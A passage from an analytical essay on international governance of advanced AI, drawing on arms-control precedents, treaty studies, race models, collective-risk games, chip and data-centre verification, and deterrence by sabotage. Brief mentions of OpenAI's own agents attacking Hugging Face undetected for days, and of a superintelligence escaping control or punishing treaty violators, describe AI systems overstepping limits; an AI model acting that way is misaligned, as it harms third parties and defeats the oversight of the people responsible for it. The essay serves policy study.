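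Secrecy didn't protect the American lead either, because Soviet spies had penetrated the bomb project. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded rival AI teams would also stay close behind a secretive leader, leaving little time for safety work at the end. That counts against any plan to race ahead and then pause just before AI becomes dangerous.

*The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) points out that after the Baruch Plan failed, governments still agreed to restrict nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, five countries kept their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any, and in return got access to civilian nuclear technology, subject to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Advancing a Global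 Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests that AI regulators could study the IAEA's combination of inspections and technical help to learn how to make compliance credible, prevent accidents and respond to emergencies.

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries. Today there are nine, but comparing that number with Kennedy's warning overstates the success of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An opinion article carried by ArcaMax counts 13 countries that had nuclear weapons, were seeking them or were considering them in about 1960, and 11 such countries today. The number of warheads has fallen much further, from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, which is still enough to destroy many countries.

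The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves only part of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Some countries gave up their nuclear ambitions because the United States promised to protect them or pressed them to stop. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and built weapons anyway. North Korea joined, then withdrew and tested a bomb. Iraq ran a secret programme while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency were visiting its declared sites, and the inspectors discovered the programme's extent only after Iraq's defeat in 1991.

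According to a work in Hatz's review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They were mainly agreeing to restrain other countries, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require the strongest countries to restrain themselves. This makes the treaty a weaker precedent than its supporters suggest.

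No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but several came close to doing so by accident or misunderstanding. Chatham House, a British think tank, documented 13 cases of near use between 1962 and 2002. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and a fellow officer talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

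### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Nearly every country has joined, but the treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

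In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to understand the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, and Russia admitted the cause of the outbreak in 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention, which almost every country had signed, therefore failed for well over a decade to stop, or even reveal, a violation of this size.

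Biological weapons are hard to police because their makers can use the same equipment as legitimate industry. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) notes that negotiators once considered restricting breweries. It also cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples wrongly seemed to show it was helping to make weapons. Governments spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect its companies' commercial secrets. AI companies have the same reason to resist inspection.

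The treaty banning chemical weapons created an inspectorate. Since the treaty came into force in 1997, its members have declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroyed all of them. Inspection did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, but inspectors helped expose the violations.

Lewis argues that there has been no biological warfare since 1972 because biological weapons, though easy to make, are unpredictable and could infect the side that uses them. Some people credit the Biological Weapons Convention instead, but the United States had already renounced the weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty, partly because they had little military value. Governments find it much easier to give up a weapon they do not want, and few see AI as unwanted.

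### Genetic engineering and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a harmless gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

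In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk work could continue in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed sealed facilities or bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the lab. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into official guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them in later years, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. Nobody has documented an epidemic caused by this research, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by genetically altered bacteria.

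Asilomar is the closest precedent for pacing, because the scientists stopped briefly, set conditions and then loosened them as they learned. But they had advantages that AI companies lack. There were few laboratories, most depended on public grants that a government could withdraw, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. The researchers could also test their fears on a small scale. Asilomar shows that scientists can pause, but because the danger turned out to be much smaller than they had feared, we don't know whether their precautions would have stopped a real disaster.

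The organisers also left biological warfare off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly beginning to apply the same techniques to weapons. Voluntary restraint worked among researchers who wanted to publish their results, but it had no effect on the Soviet weapons programme.

### Whether treaties usually work

A handful of cases cannot show how often treaties succeed. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) draws on far more evidence. Steven Hoffman, who led the work, writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 24,096 records from 11 databases for studies that measured a treaty's effects. They found 224 and combined the results of the 82 better ones.

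The studies measured very different outcomes, so the researchers converted each result to a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty. A high positive score means the treaty probably had some effect in the intended direction, but not necessarily a large one, because a tiny effect in a huge study can produce the same score as a large effect in a small study.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what their members intended, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. They add that some may have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour, possibly because repressive governments gained diplomatic rewards for signing it and faced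 almost no penalty for ignoring it.

Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no detectable difference, which suggests that published safety reports may not be enough. Treaties negotiated by more countries also did worse, perhaps because negotiators weakened the terms to satisfy everyone.

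*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* attributes the success of trade treaties to the exchange of concessions. A country that breaks its promise harms a partner, who can bring a claim against it. Governments have less reason to respond when another government mistreats its own citizens, because they lose nothing themselves. Disarmament treaties need independent inspection because every country has an interest in the others' compliance. An agreement on AI would resemble a disarmament treaty, although its members could also use trade by selling advanced chips only to countries that complied.

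Even trade rules depend on the cooperation of the most powerful countries. The World Trade Organization has had no working appeals body since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A country that loses a case can now avoid a final ruling by filing an appeal that no one can hear.

Purely voluntary agreements have an even weaker record. In 2010, members of the World Health Organization adopted a code to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers whom poorer countries need. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports that most people interviewed in four rich countries four years later said the code had not significantly changed policy. The paper explains the failure partly by three conditions that Hoffman and a colleague had proposed: countries need a selfish reason to comply, institutions need ways to encourage or punish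 them, and well-funded campaigners need to keep up the pressure.

The treaty review has limits. A finding of no measurable effect may mean that the treaty failed or that its effect could not be measured. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example. The average for environmental treaties also hides the success of the Montreal Protocol. And the review covered only treaties among three or more countries, so its results do not apply directly to a pact between the United States and China. The finding about the size of negotiations suggests that such a pact would be a better place to start than the United Nations.

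### Ostrom's conditions

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation water for generations without ruining them. She showed that people could often manage such resources themselves, without the private owners or strong government that many economists had assumed were necessary. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 allowed each family to send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as it could feed through the winter.

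Elinor Ostrom found eight conditions that lasting arrangements for managing shared resources tended to have in common. AI developers resemble herders on a shared pasture in one way, since each can gain privately by making everyone less safe. Some of Ostrom's conditions could hold between states, but several are doubtful.

| Ostrom's condition | Whether it holds between states over AI |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it | Partly: frontier developers are few, but anyone can copy an open-weight model |
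| Rules suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Doubtful: a freeze would keep the countries that are behind from catching up |
| The people affected can help change the rules | For the countries that negotiate, but most countries have little influence |
| Monitors answer to the users | Only if states accept inspection |
| Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences | Possible through trade, but useless if the first offence is catastrophic |
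| Members can settle disputes cheaply and quickly | Seldom |
| Higher authorities respect the users' right to make rules | Yes for states, but antitrust law may prevent companies from making their own |
| Small organisations work within larger ones | Yes: national regulators could enforce international rules |

The largest difference is that the communities learned by trial and error. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey took about ten years to develop a rota that gave each boat a fair turn at the best sites. Villagers could recover from a bad season and change a rule that had failed. Neighbours also met every day, so anyone who cheated risked losing the others' goodwill as well as paying a fine. States could copy much of this for the smaller harms of AI, but they cannot use trial and error to find out which rule prevents an irreversible disaster.

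### How AI differs from the earlier cases

The features that made earlier technologies easier or harder to govern apply to AI as follows.

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of actors** | A few large producers | A few states | Potentially many states and groups | Few laboratories | A few frontier developers, with others months behind |
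| **Visibility** | High: the gases stay in the air | Fairly high: large plants and detectable tests | Low | High: scientists wanted to publish | High for large data centres, low for research and copied models |
| **Commercial value** | Substantial | Low for weapons, high for nuclear power | Very low | Low at the time | Enormous |
| **Substitutes** | Replacement chemicals | Alliances and conventional weapons | Other weapons | Weakened bacteria | Narrower AI tools, for some purposes |
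| **Speed** | Decades | Years or decades | Years | Years | Months |
| **Whether failure was survivable** | Yes, if people acted within decades | Yes for one bomb, doubtful for a full war | Yes for a leak, doubtful for the worst pandemic | Probably | Yes so far, doubtful for superintelligence |

Like the technologies that were easier to govern, AI has few leading developers, and its large data centres are easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory. Its commercial value is by far the biggest obstacle, because none of the earlier agreements required companies to give up a product on which investors had staked trillions of dollars. The makers of CFCs had another product to sell. Under a ban on superintelligence, AI companies could still sell narrower tools, but they do not expect those tools to earn nearly as much.

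The slow pace of governance is nearly as serious a problem. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol, and 22 between the Baruch Plan and the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. If forecasters are right that AI could replace human AI researchers in 2027, governments have far less time to act. They have a head start, though, because people have discussed the danger for decades and several groups have already drafted treaties.

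Domestic regulation offers a more hopeful comparison. Hatz finds that the works on nuclear power, aviation and similar industries are fairly optimistic that governments can adapt proven methods to AI. Regulators in those industries make operators show that risks are below a set level, and they investigate accidents and near misses so that every operator can learn from them. Much of Amodei's proposed law follows this pattern.

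### The argument from precedent

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the chemical weapons inspectorate from 2010 to 2018, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that people have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Four days later The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes Robinson, similarly wrote that leaders had chosen to restrict nuclear weapons, ban chemical weapons and repair the ozone layer, and that decisive leadership could achieve difficult things again.

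Rival states can cooperate against a shared danger. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox, a disease that killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. But in the preface to *The Era of Global Risk*, a 2023 book he edited with Beard and colleagues, the astronomer Martin Rees writes that the world would have coped far better with Covid if countries had prepared together. He thinks politicians have little reason to prepare for dangers that are unlikely to arrive while they are in office.

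The best reply to Robinson and Üzümcü is that leaders succeeded under conditions that do not yet exist for AI. James Lewis had described three such conditions in August. Rivals must fear the same danger, they must all want to deal with it, and only a few should take part in the negotiations. American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them. Lewis sees no comparable shared fear of AI, and believes that China expects to manage the risk without a pause. He also warns that governments can use negotiations to hold back a rival. In talks on conventional weapons, China proposed thresholds that would have covered American weapons but not its own.

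The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) adds that AI fits poorly with treaties on things that states can define, limit and monitor. Its most important effects may come from how it changes other systems, including weapons. This is a serious problem for a treaty on everything AI can do, but a smaller one for a limit on the data centres that train the largest models.

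The reply shows that an agreement will be hard, but one may still be possible, because governments themselves created some of the conditions needed for earlier agreements. Members of the Montreal Protocol set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications line and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Fear can also grow quickly, as it did in the autumn of 2026. Robinson and Üzümcü are therefore right that governments should try, but the precedents give no reason to expect success without enforcement, fair terms and some compensation for those the agreement hurts.

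### The bias of looking back

Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, infers from the absence of nuclear war since 1945 that the world can build guardrails around dangerous technology. This inference suffers from survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived. If a technology had wiped out a civilisation completely, no one would be left to write its history, so everyone who looks back finds no such failure in their own past, however dangerous that past was.

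In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that leave no observers. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) had illustrated the effect with a simple model of natural catastrophes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe strikes 500 of 1,000 planets, and that intelligent life later appears on all the planets it missed but on only 50 of those it struck. Only 9 per cent of the 550 planets with observers would have a catastrophe in their history, although the true rate was 50 per cent.

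Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against the claim that estimates of risk are biased because no one could observe a history in which humanity died out. There is good reason to doubt the strongest form of this claim, because survival is more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one and so should count as some evidence of safety. Suppose people think the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to have been 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The chance of surviving 80 years is about 45 per cent in the first case and 92 per cent in the second. If survival counts as evidence, the probability that they live in the more dangerous world falls from 50 per cent to about 33 per cent; otherwise it stays at 50. Either way, they should still take the higher risk very seriously.

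This bias affects some of the historical cases much more than others. A thinner ozone layer, a laboratory leak or a single nuclear explosion would have left plenty of people to record it, so the absence of such a disaster is ordinary evidence. Even a large nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The bias is greatest for extinction, so the historical record is least informative about the outcome that people who fear superintelligence most want to prevent.

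Near misses are more informative because people survive to study them. If each of the 13 cases that Chatham House documented had carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of at least one war would have been about 23 per cent. At 5 per cent each, it would have been about 49 per cent. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but if they were in this range, luck played a large part in avoiding nuclear war.

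It also matters why a near miss did not become a disaster. When a safeguard works as designed, people have some reason to trust it next time. In 1983 the early-warning system failed, and much depended on the judgement of the officer who happened to be on duty. The attack on Hugging Face falls between these two cases, because OpenAI's staff did not notice it for several days but Hugging Face did. To learn from such incidents, regulators need to know which safeguards failed, which worked and how much depended on chance. An AI company has little incentive to tell them unless the law requires it.

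## Whether rivals would keep an agreement

An agreement on AI would last only if its members expected each other to keep it. That depends on what a country or company could gain by cheating, how soon the others would notice and what they could do about it.

### Why racing teams cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; published in an academic journal in 2016). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, and each chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its care, and the highest score wins. If the winner's care is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

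Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the level of care that serves it best, given what the others are doing.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when ability ranges from 0 to 2. With this range, a team that drops all its precautions can make up for half of the largest possible gap in ability.

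| | Teams know nobody's ability, even their own | Each team knows only its own ability | Every team knows everyone's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and each team wins less often when there are more of them, so it has less reason to be careful. But more rivals can make the race safer when ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability. If ability ranges from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is about 3 per cent with two teams but just over 1 per cent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams neglect safety in that situation, and a weak team seldom beats four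 others.

More information also tends to raise the risk. When every team's ability is public, a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that risk is lowest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. This complicates the design of an agreement, because inspections that show each country how close its rival is could speed up the race if no limits are in place. OpenAI and Anthropic took a similar risk when they published measurements of their models' progress.

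But the teams in the model cannot bargain with each other or punish cheating. If they could, the same information would help them enforce a limit. The model also assumes that taking care always slows a team down and that one winner takes everything. In practice, some safety methods improve the product and several AI companies are making money at once, so the model's percentages are not forecasts. They can still show which changes would make a race safer, and reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk in almost every case the model covers.

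### When fear makes cooperation easier

In a prisoner's dilemma, continuing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so only a penalty can change the result. A stag hunt is easier to solve. It is named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare. Everyone would rather share the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave should go after the hare. The hunters therefore need confidence in each other more than penalties.

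Fear of a shared disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the race between two developers, each gets 3 points if both slow down, 2 if both continue, 4 if it alone continues, and 1 if it alone slows down. Suppose two countries face the same choice with the same scores, but if either continues, there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that takes 20 points from each. That risk lowers each country's expected score by 2 points in every case except the one where both slow down.

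| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by slowing down if B does too, but still does better by continuing if B continues. With these invented figures, the incentives change once the chance of catastrophe passes 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of 20 points is one point, which is what a country gains by cheating.

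Cooperation also requires less trust when the danger is greater. When the risk is 10 per cent, A should slow down if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. When the risk is 30 per cent, that threshold falls to about 17 per cent.

Both sides have to be afraid, however. If B puts the risk at 2 per cent, it expects to score 3.6 by continuing alone and 3 by slowing down, so it continues. A expects this and continues too, however frightened it is. The same happens if each country trusts its own engineers and fears only the other's. If James Lewis is right that China expects to manage the danger without a pause, that expectation is a more serious obstacle than a general lack of trust would be. Evidence that convinced both governments of the same danger might do more to sustain an agreement than a larger penalty would.

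### One mistaken developer is enough

Developers who all want to avoid disaster can still cause one if any of them misjudges a risk, for example by publishing a dangerous system it believes is safe. If each of ten developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a step safe, the chance that at least one takes it is about 40 per cent. The chance is about 10 per cent with two developers and about 92 per cent with fifty.

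When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It would remain a problem even if the race ended and nobody was selfish or reckless.

Developers could reduce the risk of a wrong approval by deciding together. If six of the ten had to approve the step, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of a wrong approval would fall to about three in a million. But real developers read the same research and rely on similar tests, so a flaw in those tests could mislead most of them at once, and a vote would then help much less. Giving every developer a veto would make it more likely that the group blocked a safe step. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, this would happen about 40 per cent of the time.

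### Experiments with a shared danger

Researchers have tested whether groups will pay to avoid a common disaster. The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in 2008, in which students played the role of countries facing climate change. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the rules. Each of six players received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had not contributed. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the game.

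Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one of ten did when it was 50 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent.

When the risk of loss was 10 per cent, it was sensible for groups to fail. A player who paid a fair share of €20 would keep €20, while one who paid nothing would keep €36 on average even if the group failed. At 90 per cent, paying nothing left an average of only €4, so the groups that failed gave up money they could easily have saved. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most groups missed the target by a small margin, so their members had paid nearly the full amount needed and still risked losing the rest of their money.

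Milinski's players knew exactly how much their group had to contribute. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players don't know this. They put students into groups of ten and let them contribute chips, some costing 10 cents and others €1. If a group contributed enough chips, each member avoided a loss of €15. When players knew that the target was 150 chips, most groups reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed.

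Suppose a group has promised exactly 150 chips, each worth €1. If the target is known to be 150, a player who holds back one chip saves €1 but makes the group miss the target and loses €15. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back one chip raises the chance of failure by only 1 percentage point, so the player saves €1 at an expected cost of 15 cents. Every player has the same incentive, so the group falls far short.

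*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, published in 2014, reports a later experiment in which Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. By the same arithmetic, players should cooperate only if the range is narrower than about 15 chips, because each chip is then worth more than it costs. The students behaved much as predicted, and near the dividing line a little more uncertainty was enough to turn success into failure.

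Uncertainty about AI is far wider than that. METR's estimates of how long a task a model can complete could be wrong by a factor of more than two in either direction, and nobody knows what length of task would be dangerous. Each country could tell itself that one more model would probably make no difference. Recognising the danger may still help countries cooperate, even if they don't know where it begins. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing none.

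Climate Central reports that Barrett doubts scientists could ever reduce the uncertainty about the climate threshold enough. Science 2.0 quotes his advice to use trade restrictions or technology standards instead of relying on fear of a threshold. For AI, this would mean setting a limit that inspectors can measure, such as an amount of compute, and penalising countries that exceed it. The other members could then penalise a country for going 1 per cent over the limit, even though the excess would not itself cause a disaster.

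### From students to states

These games are better evidence about incentives than about how often states will cooperate. The students played anonymously for a few dozen euros and never met again. Governments negotiate for years, employ experts and can retaliate, which should help them cooperate. But they also answer to voters, armies and companies that may disagree about the country's goals.

Cooperation on AI is harder than cooperation in the game because a country that broke an agreement might hope to dominate its rivals, while a student who cheated saved a few euros. The students also agreed about the rules, including that a disaster was possible, but governments dispute whether superintelligence is dangerous at all.

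Inequality is another difference. *Resource heterogeneity* describes a version of Milinski's game in which players started with amounts from €20 to €60, and poorer players tended to carry an unfairly large share of the burden. States can refuse such terms, as the Soviet Union did when it rejected the Baruch Plan.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that players in a collective-risk game did better when they could tell each other how they felt about its progress, even in culturally mixed groups. The messages kept cooperative players from giving up when their group fell behind, but had no effect on determined free riders. If that carries over to diplomacy, regular contact could keep willing governments from abandoning an agreement after a setback, but it would not stop a government set on cheating.

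### What inspectors could check

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. In a stag hunt, it gives the parties the confidence they need to cooperate, and in a prisoner's dilemma, it lets them identify whom to punish. The table lists the main methods for AI.

| What to check | How | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory records, customs data and location checks | Smuggled chips and chips sold before the agreement |
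| Data centres | Satellite images and visits | Small, disguised or underground sites |
| Energy use | Electricity records and signs of cooling | Sites that use no more power than a factory |
| Training records | Repeating randomly chosen parts of the training | Work on chips that nobody declared |
| People | Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Small, loyal or frightened teams |

AI chips are the best place to start inspections because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips outside China, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest details. Inspectors at a few factories could count most new chips as they were made. They would also need access to Chinese factories, which produce chips for Huawei and others.

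Inspectors can help verify a chip's location by sending it a message from a server and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one thousandth of a second means the chip is less than 150 kilometres from the server. Nvidia was building similar software by late 2025. The method does not show what the chip is doing.

Large data centres are hard to hide. One with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 140 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, which is roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes use. In 2025 the non-profit research group Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the largest sites' power capacity, based on satellite images and building permits, so intelligence agencies should be able to do more.

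Inspectors who find a data centre still have to establish whether it is training a forbidden model. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, then repeat short pieces of the recorded training to see whether the fingerprints matched. If 5 per cent of the pieces were false, checking 60 at random would expose the fraud about 95 per cent of the time. The inspectors would need secure equipment, since neither country would let the other's officials carry away its models.

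*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, combines six largely independent approaches to verification. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. If each approach had a 30 per cent chance of catching a secret project, and all six were truly independent, together they would catch it 88 per cent of the time. The chance would be lower against a state that could both tamper with devices and intimidate its scientists. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI in this way, but much of the equipment does not exist yet or has never been tested against a serious attempt to defeat it.

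### What a cheat could hide

Chips that have already left the factory leave a serious gap. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in the previous year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 chips were all as fast as H100s and worked together at full speed, they would need less than three months to perform 10²⁷ operations, the most that Aguirre would allow for any model. Spreading the chips out would make them harder to spot than gathering them in one place, but it would also slow them down.

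Smaller projects are much harder to find. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, a model that competed with leading American ones, on 2,048 chips in under two months. A cluster of that size needs about 3 megawatts and could be mistaken for an ordinary factory.

Better training methods make small clusters more dangerous every year. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s, running at full speed, would take about 32 years to train a model that requires 10²⁷ operations. The MIRI researchers cite a rate of progress at which the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years the same site could train an equally capable model in about 14 months, and after five years in about seven weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

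Limits on ideas and copied models are the hardest to verify. A discovery that halves the cost of training may fit on a few pages. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a portable drive can hold. Inspectors cannot search every laptop, so they would have to depend mainly on informers and on watching for the large machines that make these ideas and models useful.

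Scher and colleagues expected that governments would also have to control how people use existing models once AI could do much of the work of building AI. Checking this is also difficult because a data centre that answers customers' questions and one that runs thousands of automated researchers may use the same model on the same chips. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to see customers' requests or the models' output, which companies and governments would strongly resist.

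This suggests that verification could support a limit on the largest training projects for a few years if governments build and test the equipment, though it could not guarantee that nobody is making progress.

### Penalties and chip controls

A penalty deters cheating when its size, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the gain. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country gains one point by continuing while the other slows down. If inspectors catch four cheats in ten, the penalty must exceed two and a half points. Better inspection allows milder penalties, which members are more likely to impose.

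The penalty must also take effect early enough to stop the violator. Members can cut off trade with a country that has slightly exceeded a limit, but sanctions may no longer matter to a country that already controls a superintelligence, and they would be pointless if it had lost control of one. Limits therefore have to be set far enough below the danger point that members can detect a violation, agree on a response and carry it out before the violator can reach that point.

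Advanced chips suit this purpose because members could sell them to countries that complied and withhold them from those that didn't. The United States already withholds them from China, but to compete with it rather than to punish it for breaking an agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

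Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping these controls. The controls may preserve an American lead long enough for American companies to slow down safely. But the threat of withholding chips gives China little reason to accept inspections if the chips will be withheld anyway. The threat also weakens as China learns to make its own. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to develop domestic chips, although he thought they were probably many years behind.

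The United States could sell China better chips on the condition that they carry monitoring devices and go only to inspected sites. This would give China a reason to join an agreement and make its compliance easier to check, but it would also make China's AI more capable. The exchange would be worthwhile only if the inspections were hard to evade.

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) suggests that a future superintelligence, rather than governments, could punish those who break an AI agreement. Manheim proposes a widely endorsed public statement that violators should lose more than they gained. A superintelligence that shared ordinary human values would learn of the statement from its training data and deny violators their reward or punish them. Manheim argues that it would be foolish to build a superintelligence that did not care about treachery,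 because its makers could not trust it either.

The idea would take almost no effort to carry out, and it might trouble a developer who was already hesitating. Its weakness is that a system might faithfully obey its owners and ignore everyone else. Manheim thinks such a system would be disastrous for its makers, but a dictator might consider it ideal. A cheat could also train the model to disregard the statement. And people who fear losing control of AI may not want to encourage a superintelligence to decide whom to punish. Manheim says the agreement would not be enough to ensure safety and hopes only to shift incentives a little.

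### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, assume that states may not reach an agreement. If one country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of the technology, and so would have strong reasons to sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

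Rivals would escalate in steps, beginning with spying on AI projects. They could then secretly corrupt a training run, using hackers or company insiders. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the site. To make the standoff safer, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states explain these steps to each other in advance and build large data centres far from cities.

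The proposal has a large advantage over a treaty in that rivals do not have to sign anything. Knowing that its data centres are easy to damage may deter even a government that distrusts every promise. Deterrence could also lead rivals to negotiate, since accepting inspections to prove that a project is harmless is easier than living with constant sabotage.

The analogy with nuclear weapons is weak in the most important respect. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage has to come beforehand, based on a guess about how close a rival is. OpenAI took days to notice that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face, so a foreign intelligence agency could easily miss a breakthrough or imagine one. A government that expected an attack might also hurry to finish, hide its work underground or strike first.

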